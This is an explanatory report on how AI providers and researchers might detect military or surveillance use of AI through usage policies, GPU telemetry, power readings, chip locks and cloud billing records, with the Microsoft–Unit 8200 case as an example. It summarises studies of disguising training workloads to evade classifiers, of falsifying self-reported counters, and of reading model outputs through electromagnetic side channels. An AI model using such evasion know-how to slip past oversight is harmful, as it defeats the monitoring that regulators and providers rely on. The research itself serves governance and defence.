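# Triggers that flag or halt AI activity suspected of military or surveillance use

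## What a functional trigger is and what it has to recognise

A functional trigger is a rule for monitoring what an AI system or its user is doing and flagging or stopping the work when the pattern suggests a forbidden use, in this case military work or surveillance. The term covers a family of proposals and practices, but no company sells a product by that name and no technical standard defines it. Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell access to them, already use parts of the idea every day. For instance, the help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using automated systems and human review to look for "activity and behavior" that suggests misuse.

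Providers of general-purpose models have reason to monitor how customers use them, because they never meet most of those customers and some break the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance and conventional weapons among seven areas in which the company disrupted operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The case for monitoring activity as well as the text of conversations is that text is easy to change. A customer can describe a targeting program as a video game, but it ought to be harder to build and run that program without the computing load, file transfers and database queries it needs. Most of the difficulty is that those traces may not look any different from the traces of a real video game.

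### Signal, threshold and response

A trigger consists of a signal, a threshold and a response. For example, a provider might count how many different people an account looks up in an hour (the signal), set a limit of 500 (the threshold), and send every account above the limit to a human reviewer (the response). Lowering the limit to 50 would catch smaller operations, but also many more innocent customers. Replacing the reviewer with an automatic shutdown would do much more harm to customers flagged by mistake.

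The threshold often applies to a score instead of a plain count. A classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories such as allowed and suspect, gives each case a score, and the provider decides how high the score must be to trigger a response. Responses also vary. Anthropic reserves the right to warn a customer or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, and it also runs safeguards that block single outputs in real time. Anthropic states in its policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This caveat is sensible because a provider can tolerate far more mistakes in withholding single answers than in closing accounts.

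Signals come from several places, and different parties hold them. At the lowest level, processors report telemetry, meaning readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which whoever operates the machine can collect. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, knows who pays, how many machines the customer uses and for how long. Network traffic shows how much data moves, when and to what address, even where encryption hides the contents. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools, and each tool call (a search, an opened file, a database query, a command) can leave a line in a log. The highest level is the text, which consists of the prompts people write and the outputs the model returns.

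Load, volume, timing, tool calls and data flows are activity-level signals. They provide evidence of what someone is doing without requiring a judgement about what individual messages say. Content-based monitoring means reading prompts and outputs to find forbidden requests. The distinction is blurred for agents because tool calls also contain content. For example, the log of a database query may well include the name of the person searched for.

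### Counting the mistakes

Any trigger will miss some forbidden work and flag some innocent work. Four measures describe how often these errors happen, and they can be defined using invented figures for a provider with 10,000 accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden use | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted use | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden cases that the trigger catches, in this example 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are forbidden, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are forbidden, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

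These measures are easy to confuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise this trigger as catching 80% of offenders while flagging only 2% of honest customers, even though seven out of ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers. Precision depends on the base rate of offenders as well as the quality of the trigger, so the same trigger can be much less precise in one population of customers than in another.

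None of this arithmetic can start until somebody has decided which accounts belong in the top row of the table.

### What the providers forbid

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" use outright until 2024, and that in 2025 Google reversed its own ban on surveillance and on technologies meant mainly to injure people. Knowing that the customer is an army is no longer enough to establish a violation, as it mostly was under OpenAI's old rule.

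Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, governs how customers use the company's products and does not exclude any industry as such. Its weapons rules cover software as well as design and production. Customers may not use the company's model, Claude, to develop or operate components for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or to put weapons on drones. Its surveillance rules bar tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics, communications or associations, whether live or from old records. The named examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. Tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud checks on a bank account, remains permitted, as does aggregated or anonymised analysis, so long as neither serves a banned purpose. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of this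 year's changes clarify older rules, and the revision draws on new patterns of misuse in weapons development and surveillance.

OpenAI's rules are shorter and in one respect broader. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. They separately ban any use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. They also ban real-time biometric identification in public places, and they prohibit customers from monitoring or profiling people's private information without authorisation.

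Google's wording is the most permissive. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates violence and content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, but it does not name weapons, and it allows exceptions where large public benefits outweigh the harm. Google's acceptable use rules for its Maps Platform do mention weapons, but they prohibit only assistance with uses that are illegal or probably illegal.

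A trigger tuned to one company's rules would therefore misfire at another's. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that the phrase "AI in the military domain" covers everything from logistics, training and predictive maintenance to autonomous weapons. For example, an army might predict when its supply trucks will need new brakes using the same software that a haulage firm runs. Neither Anthropic's weapons clauses nor Google's generative AI policy clearly covers this use, but at OpenAI it would probably count as a national security purpose and need approval first.

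### Same act, different customer

The rules also depend on who the customer is. Anthropic's policy lets it tailor use restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal powers of certain government customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis by carefully selected government bodies as an example of what such a contract may permit, while the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay in place. The factors Anthropic weighs include the agency's legal authority, the safeguards against misuse and the degree of independent and democratic oversight. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* mentions combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. Much of that work presumably involves tracking people without their consent, which would breach the policy if a private detective did it with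 the same model.

OpenAI's public policy bans weapons use for everyone but allows case-by-case exceptions, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI states that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate substantial parts of targeting call for heightened scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a Pentagon contract that permits "all lawful purposes" within stated limits. A program that ranks possible targets could therefore violate the policy on a start-up's account but be allowed on the account of a defence ministry with an approved exception.

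The law provides only a partly firmer line than company policy. In a statement about its contracts with the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, Anthropic noted that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work but opposes mass domestic surveillance even where current law permits it. An agency could therefore lawfully analyse purchased location data in a way its own supplier forbids, and the supplier might accept much the same analysis if the people in the data lived abroad.

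### Purpose is not an operation

These rules depend on consent, authorisation, what a tool is "designed" for and what somebody acts "in order to" achieve. Chips, invoices and logs don't record these things. "Military" and "surveillance" describe a purpose, a user and a legal authority, but a trigger can detect only operations, such as the number of machines used, the number of queries run or the joining of two files. When a civilian job and a military or surveillance job consist of the same steps, the work is dual-use, and its operations alone cannot settle whether a rule forbids it. Under OpenAI's principles, the distinction between attack and defence similarly depends on an operation's "purpose, context, and intended effects".

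Some researchers want to define military AI by behaviour. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. It must depend on machine learning in a way that brings risks peculiar to AI, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain, and its AI must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force with some degree of autonomy. The criteria do not rely on labels like "fully autonomous". They are of limited help in designing a trigger, because they suit a regulator who can examine a whole weapon system and already knows that it belongs to a military. A provider usually sees only a fragment, such as a request for code that picks out vehicles in aerial photographs, and the second criterion depends on how the answer is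 used after it leaves the provider's computers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI as unusually small.

For example, a customer might ask a coding agent for software that maps where phones have been. A mobile network records each call or data session with the phone's number, the time and the mast that handled it, and a second table gives the coordinates of every mast. The software would look up each mast, sort the records by phone and time, and draw each phone's approximate positions on a map as a dated trail. This is a routine task that a coding agent can do quickly.

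Suppose first that the customer is a network engineer who wants to know where calls drop as people drive from one mast's range into the next. She runs the program over millions of phones and doesn't care who owns them. If she removes the phone numbers or works with totals, Anthropic's exemption for aggregated and anonymised analysis covers her.

A mountain rescue service needs the same program to locate the phone of one walker who has not come home. Read literally, Anthropic's rule could prohibit this, because the rescuers are tracking a person's location without consent and the exemptions do not mention emergencies. Hardly anyone would want a trigger to stop them. Google's exception for public benefit would fit the case better.

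A secret police force uses AI to learn who stood in a square during a protest and whose homes they went to afterwards. Anthropic's ban describes this use almost exactly, including the previously collected data and the focus on people's associations.

The code could be identical in all three cases. The number of phones would not reliably identify the police either. The engineer's job covers the most phones and the rescuers' the fewest, while the police might search for everyone in the square or for a single dissident. A threshold on the number of phones would flag the engineer first, and one low enough to catch the search for the dissident would also catch the search for the walker. Computing load is even less useful, because sorting and matching tables is routine for a modern server. The provider may not see any phone records, because a customer can have the agent write the program using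 made-up sample data and then run it on private machines.

Some later steps would give evidence, of varying strength, about the customer's purpose. The police are more likely to match numbers against a register of names, keep a list of people to follow, ask for an alert when two phones meet, and continue for months. An agent's log could show all of this if the agent does the work. But rescuers also attach a name to a number, and a bank's fraud team keeps watch lists and alerts with its customers' agreement. The steps also don't show whether the customer has a warrant, a contract or anyone's consent.

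Providers learn those facts mostly by asking customers. OpenAI requires approval before national security or police work begins, and Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. Applicants can lie, and a secret police force would probably register as an ordinary business, such as a telephone company. But a trigger can still compare an account's activity with its declared purpose. An account that registered for network engineering but looks up the same forty people every night should be reviewed, even though neither the registration nor the queries would justify a review alone.

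## Signals from chips and power supplies

A provider that wants to compare an account's activity with its declared purpose can start with the hardware. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once. A working GPU draws current, heats up and fills its memory in patterns that depend on the job. Measurements of these patterns are easy to collect and do not include anybody's messages. Several experiments in 2026 showed that they can reveal what kind of computation a chip is doing. The researchers wanted to check whether a country or company was keeping to an agreement that limits the training of large AI models, not to detect military or surveillance use.

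### Why training leaves its own trace

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many examples. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or label a photograph. Each step of training has three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chip calculates how much each parameter contributed to the errors. In the optimizer update, the chip adjusts the parameters to make the errors smaller. Inference needs only the forward pass.

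The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a page of text therefore uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. During the optimizer update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw dips briefly before the next batch begins. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this update is the most distinctive feature of training.

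Large training runs also need very fast links between chips, because groups of chips working on different examples must keep combining their results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, would require each group of 128 GPUs to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes a second for inference, because only text goes in and out. Newer training methods narrow this gap considerably but do not close it.

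During inference, a language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes its answer one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws more power, while the speed of decode depends mostly on memory. Prefill can therefore look a lot like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 deliberately awkward ways of running models without training them, and in 101 of these the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range of training. A trigger that flagged all chips under heavy load would raise many false alarms, so a useful one has to examine how the readings change over time.

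### From readings to a decision

Rahman and Tajdari's system reads nine counters once a second through Nvidia's standard GPU management software. The counters cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the job down.

The system then splits the readings into windows, typically 30 seconds long. A 30-second window holds 30 readings of each of nine counters, or 270 numbers, which the software converts into 166 summary figures called features. Of these, 117 are basic statistics, 13 for each counter, such as the average, maximum and spread. Most of the others describe change over time. One measures how closely the power draw matches the power draw five seconds earlier, and the match will be close if the job repeats every five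 seconds. Others track how quickly memory fills up and how much of the time the chip is idle.

A two-stage classifier makes the decision. Each stage is a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees that vote. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the power draw varies by more than a certain amount. An algorithm chooses the questions using recordings of jobs whose type is already known. The first forest decides whether the job is machine learning or something else, such as a physics simulation or cryptocurrency mining. If it is machine learning, the second forest decides whether it is training or inference. The second forest uses the rhythm and shape of the signals rather than the absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, because those levels vary between chips and an operator can adjust them.

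The output is a probability that the chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari suggest a low threshold for a regulator looking for secret training and a higher one for a cloud company that wants to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

### How well the classifiers work

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to large data-centre processors. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work. The classifier put 98.2% of windows in the right category, with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The false positives were other work labelled as training, so this rate does not estimate how often the classifier would wrongly flag somebody for military work. Precision was 97.4% on these mostly training runs, and would be lower in a data centre where training is rare.

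When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on it, accuracy stayed above 99%. They also tested 20 families of methods for disguising training workloads as something else. Accuracy averaged 92.2% on families left out of the classifier's training data, but was only 43% on the hardest one, where the attacker knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time, so an operator would have to keep inventing new ones. The tests left out some of the most common work in real data centres, including models that serve many users at once and routine data processing.

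Another weakness is that the monitored computer reports its own counters, so somebody who controls the whole machine can falsify them. This is less of a problem for a cloud company watching a tenant, because the tenant controls only the programs, not the system underneath.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the problem by measuring current from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 genuine recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 open-weight language models (models whose parameters are public) and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A similar two-stage forest distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The results barely changed when they kept only one reading in 256.

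The researchers also made 680 recordings of disguised training. When tested on each kind of disguise after learning from the others, the classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds and between 48% and 88% of the fourth. Adding a rule that detected the optimizer update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, which might deter a commercial customer, but a state with a secret programme could accept the delay.

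A single meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. In large training runs, thousands of GPUs compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a site and, with only two meter readings a second, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and they acknowledge that the meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself. Any other load with a similar cycle would also set it off.

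Power draw is not even a reliable guide to how much computing takes place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe the power P that a chip draws with a simple equation:

P = r × F + P₀

A machine's power draw depends on the number of operations it performs per second, the energy each operation uses, and the overhead from cooling, idle circuits and the like. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the voltage, where the chip stores its data and even the values it multiplies. Suppose one job performs 100 trillion operations a second at two trillionths of a joule each, and another performs 200 trillion at one trillionth of a joule each. Both add 200 watts, so a power reading cannot distinguish them. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 GPUs, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out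 hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. If the inspector can also re-run the declared work under strict conditions, the limit falls to about 6%.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

A classifier trained in one laboratory may also fail to recognise some ordinary work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings from an H200. At its standard threshold, the version hardened against disguise labelled every window of ordinary prompt-reading as training. The other version made this mistake 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector could not have known in advance which failure to expect.

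Kimpson therefore tested the narrower question of whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who proposed giving inspectors temporary access to the code so that they could record what permitted work looks like. Kimpson defined permitted work as reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. A model learned the pattern of current for these three activities and flagged anything that did not resemble them, without needing examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. When run as a continuous monitor, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time.

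This is the hardware equivalent of checking an account against its registration, and it can similarly flag honest customers who change what they do. When Kimpson left prompt-reading out of the reference recordings, the monitor flagged all prompt-reading. When the references came from a few minutes of text generation on one day, it flagged 29% of the text generation on other days. The monitor also raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip ran undeclared jobs that had nothing to do with AI. Those alarms were correct, but they show that an alarm alone establishes little. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The test used one GPU and one small model. A cloud company whose customers change their programs every week would presumably have to keep making new recordings.

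### From the kind of computation to its purpose

Providers' rules on weapons and surveillance do not depend on whether a customer is doing training or inference. Using a hosted model such as Claude to rank bombing targets and using it to plan a wedding are both inference, so a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference would put them in the same category. Detecting training is slightly more useful. If a start-up declares that it runs a customer-service chatbot but its rented GPUs spend weeks training a model, the provider has a reason to ask why, though the start-up may well be training a better chatbot.

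Scher and Thiergart expect high-level chip readings to be "data agnostic", meaning that they depend very little on what the data is about. For example, they expect a model to produce very similar readings whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. They did not test this, but it fits the way language models work. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers through the same series of layers, which multiply it by large tables of parameters. Questions about a football match and a missile battery put different numbers into these multiplications, but the chip performs roughly the same number of them in much the same order. A longer question creates more work, but length is a poor indicator of hostile intent.

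Scher and Thiergart see this as an advantage because inspectors could check a data centre without learning the secrets its models handle. But it seriously limits a trigger meant to recognise military or surveillance work.

Finer measurements can expose content. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe close to the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, while it ran a language model. They used the processor's electromagnetic emissions to identify which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was producing, with 97.2% accuracy. The limit that Scher and Thiergart describe therefore applies to coarse readings, such as power draw once a second, but not to all hardware measurements. A trigger that used the finer kind would in effect read customers' text, giving up the privacy that made hardware readings attractive.

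Hardware readings are also harder to attribute when a model is hosted. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their description of data-centre loads that a system serving a language model processes many requests together in a batch, which changes at every step as requests come and go. The chip's power draw then reflects a mixture of requests, which may well come from different customers. Attribution is easier when one customer rents whole machines, for example to run an open-weight model.

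A few narrow workloads might still stand out, though this is conjecture because none of these experiments recorded a surveillance or weapons workload. The most plausible candidate is continuous video analysis. If an operator analyzed images from 200 cameras five times a second, the chips would have to process 1,000 images every second, day and night, whereas a chatbot's load falls when its users sleep. Face recognition might add a little more work whenever a crowd walks past, because the system has to compare each face with a register. But a supermarket chain that measures its queues, or a factory that inspects bottles, would also produce a steady load around the clock, and the supermarket's load might rise with the crowd as well.

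Transcribing phone calls in bulk could also produce a recognisable pattern, with long audio going in and short text coming out, but the trace would probably be much the same for intercepted calls as for podcasts. Rahman and Tajdari included runs of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, in their data and counted them as ordinary inference. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, so they are unlikely to distinguish a simulated warhead from a simulated car crash. Some military AI would escape this kind of monitoring altogether, because the software that steers a drone can run on the drone itself.

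*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved whether cloud companies could use the data they already hold on customers and workloads to tell that an inference job involves malicious cyberactivity. The experiments of 2026 do not settle that question. Recognising surveillance is probably at least as hard, because so much of it consists of routine searching and matching.

### Chips that need permission to run

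A chip could also enforce a rule directly, by slowing down or stopping. Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use. Cloud records, coarse power monitoring and workload classification among cooperative customers are already deployable. Built-in off-switches and secure on-chip counters that limit computation still need research. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power draw, and that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers on disguised workloads. The experiments published since June have begun to fill both gaps, but the enforcement mechanisms are still mostly designs.

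*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents offline licensing as a pause button for AI development. Each licence lets a chip perform a set number of operations, which the chip counts. When it reaches the limit, the chip shuts down or slows severely until its user obtains another licence. The licence can arrive on a physical medium, so the scheme also works on computers with no internet connection. The issuing authority would have to sign each licence cryptographically to prevent forgery.

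Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the lock across the chip to make it harder to remove. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of circuitry that the chip needs to function, so an attacker would have to get around every block without damaging the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, which is under 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100.

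Slowing a chip down causes less disruption than stopping it. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed controls that restrict a GPU's memory system while it runs. In simulations, cutting a resource to one eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a second. The controls can be selective. Shrinking the cache, a fast memory for data that the processor needs repeatedly, drastically slows prompt-reading but hardly affects text generation. Delaying the cache's responses mainly slows text generation. A separate trigger, such as an order from a trusted authority, would activate the controls.

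Limits on the links between chips would work similarly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of capping the connection between groups of 128 GPUs at one megabit a second. Text would still get through, but large training runs would become impractically slow. Nobody would need to examine what the chips were doing, though the cap would not affect a surveillance system that only uses a finished model.

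None of these designs tests what a chip is being used for. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the grounds for withholding a licence are that a chip has moved to a prohibited country, has links to a banned actor or falls under new export controls. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest to a rule about use, proposing that chips could help their users prove compliance with the conditions of an export licence.

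Secure hardware might be able to prove that a chip performed fewer than a certain number of operations, or that it ran only an approved program, but it could not prove that the program served a civilian purpose. To enforce a ban on surveillance this way, an authority would have to turn the ban into a list of permitted programs. Network engineers, mountain rescue services and secret police can all use software that maps the locations of phones, so the list would have to permit it for all three or for none.

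A licensing authority could still refuse to renew a chip's licence after learning of a forbidden use in some other way, such as from an inspector or a whistleblower. People would make the judgement and the chip would enforce it. This could be valuable against somebody who runs an open-weight model on private machines, because no provider can close their account. It would also be crude, since a locked chip stops every job, including permitted ones.

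The locks are some way from ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved, and warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle to remote shutdown, because many states would not give an outside authority the power to disable their chips; defence ministries would have more reason than most to refuse.

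## Signals from accounts, billing and network traffic

A cloud provider records each customer's name and payment details, which services they buy, how much storage they use, when their machines run and where users sign in. It can often tell that two accounts share a payment card or an administrator. Unlike power readings, these records link activity to a named customer.

The best-documented test of such records involves an Israeli intelligence unit that used Microsoft's services to handle millions of recorded phone calls. Journalists raised the alarm, and only later did the records help Microsoft justify cutting off some of the unit's services.

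### What cloud companies already collect

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argued that cloud companies should help governments enforce AI rules, much as banks watch for money laundering and airlines check who boards. They noted that these companies already gather customer data for billing, marketing, improving their services and meeting legal duties. A cloud company has at least billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably enough to estimate how much computation a job used and to judge whether it was, for instance, a large training run. Learning finer details, such as the type of training data, would require direct access to the customer's code and files.

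Their proposal targeted developers of the most advanced AI, whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and excluded services that sell access to a ready-made model. A surveillance operation might never train a model, and its bill could be mostly for storage, transcription and translation.

Cloud companies can also check their customers' identities. A 2023 US executive order would have required them to verify who their foreign customers were and report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who used very large amounts of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

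Export law gives American companies a separate reason to question customers. The US Commerce Department's long-standing guidance for exporters lists warning signs, such as a buyer who is reluctant to explain what a product is for, or a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business. A seller who notices one should inquire before going ahead. In May 2025 the department warned that supplying computing power to train AI models for companies based in China and certain other countries can require a licence if the supplier knows the models will serve military intelligence.

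These warning signs apply easily to cloud accounts. For example, a provider is likely to question a small bakery that rents 500 GPUs. But the signs work best on customers who hide their purpose badly, and are of little use when the customer is openly an army and the provider has agreed to serve it.

### Phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. It reported that the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters relied on 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and on leaked Microsoft documents.

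The reporters wrote that Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure. Until then, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Sources said the new goal was to store "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military kept 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while several sources credited the archive with preventing attacks on Israelis. Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli army denied that Microsoft had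 done any work with it on storing or processing data.

Sales records had already shown some of the army's activity. Earlier in 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* used leaked commercial records to trace what dozens of army units had bought. In October 2023, when the war in Gaza began, the army's monthly use of Azure's AI services was seven times its September level. By March 2024 it was 64 times the September level. In the first year of the war, translation accounted for about half of the average monthly use and OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a quarter. The army also bought tools for transcribing speech and analysing documents.

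*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, drew on internal company data. It reported that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data the army stored with Microsoft doubled by July 2024, to more than 13,600 terabytes.

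Almost any growth threshold would have flagged this customer in the first month of the war. But an army at war buys more of everything, and the leaked records did not show how the units used the tools. An army could use translation for intercepted calls, captured documents or messages to foreign suppliers. Mednick and colleagues learned the purpose from an Israeli intelligence officer, who said the army used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance.

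Microsoft first responded with an internal review and additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

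The August article led to a second review, for which Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in a 25 September 2025 email, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the reviewers had examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

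The recordings had probably been moved by then. *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian story published in the Irish Examiner, reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved it out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

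Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* left the factual findings unchanged. In it, the company promised improvements in five areas, including tougher checks before signing national security contracts, closer management of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews when a sensitive project or the political situation changes. Employees can now report concerns anonymously through a new channel. The company is also re-examining what should trigger additional checks on a customer.

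Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, reported that senior people at Microsoft had worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. The head of the Israeli business has since left. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, adds that Microsoft put the subsidiary under the management of Microsoft France.

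Another complaint followed on 7 December 2026. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* describes a petition by rights groups to the Dutch data protection authority about an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups allege that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the app's monitoring, security and authentication. Their evidence consists of technical logs from a whistleblower inside Microsoft.

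### Why the alarm came from outside

Journalism prompted the second review. The Guardian's September story attributes Microsoft's decision directly to the August investigation, and IHRB reaches the same conclusion. Smith thanked the Guardian and noted that its sources had information Microsoft "could not access" because of its customer privacy commitments. Neither his email nor the final summary mentions an automatic alarm.

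In Microsoft's case, billing records were more useful for testing an accusation than for producing one. The company already had its sales records in May 2025, when its first review found no violation. By August it had a much more specific allegation, which named a unit, a type of file and a country. A large bill for Dutch storage means little by itself, but it is good supporting evidence for a claim that call recordings are stored in a Dutch data centre.

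A less charitable explanation is that people inside the company already knew enough. +972 Magazine cited an internal document describing daily contact between Microsoft and the unit, and an intelligence source who thought the purpose was obvious to anybody who heard that the unit had run out of server space for audio files. Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. It denies that its leaders knew of or supported the surveillance project. But if some local staff did know, an automatic flag would have helped only if it reached somebody at headquarters, because the team closest to the customer had reasons to dismiss it.

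One case cannot show how often billing triggers succeed, partly because a trigger that quietly stopped a customer might never be reported. It does suggest that a better trigger would combine several signals, since a threshold on storage alone would also flag film studios and hospitals. A rule that required an intelligence agency as the customer, thousands of terabytes of storage, and heavy use of both transcription and translation would flag very few accounts, so a person could review each one.

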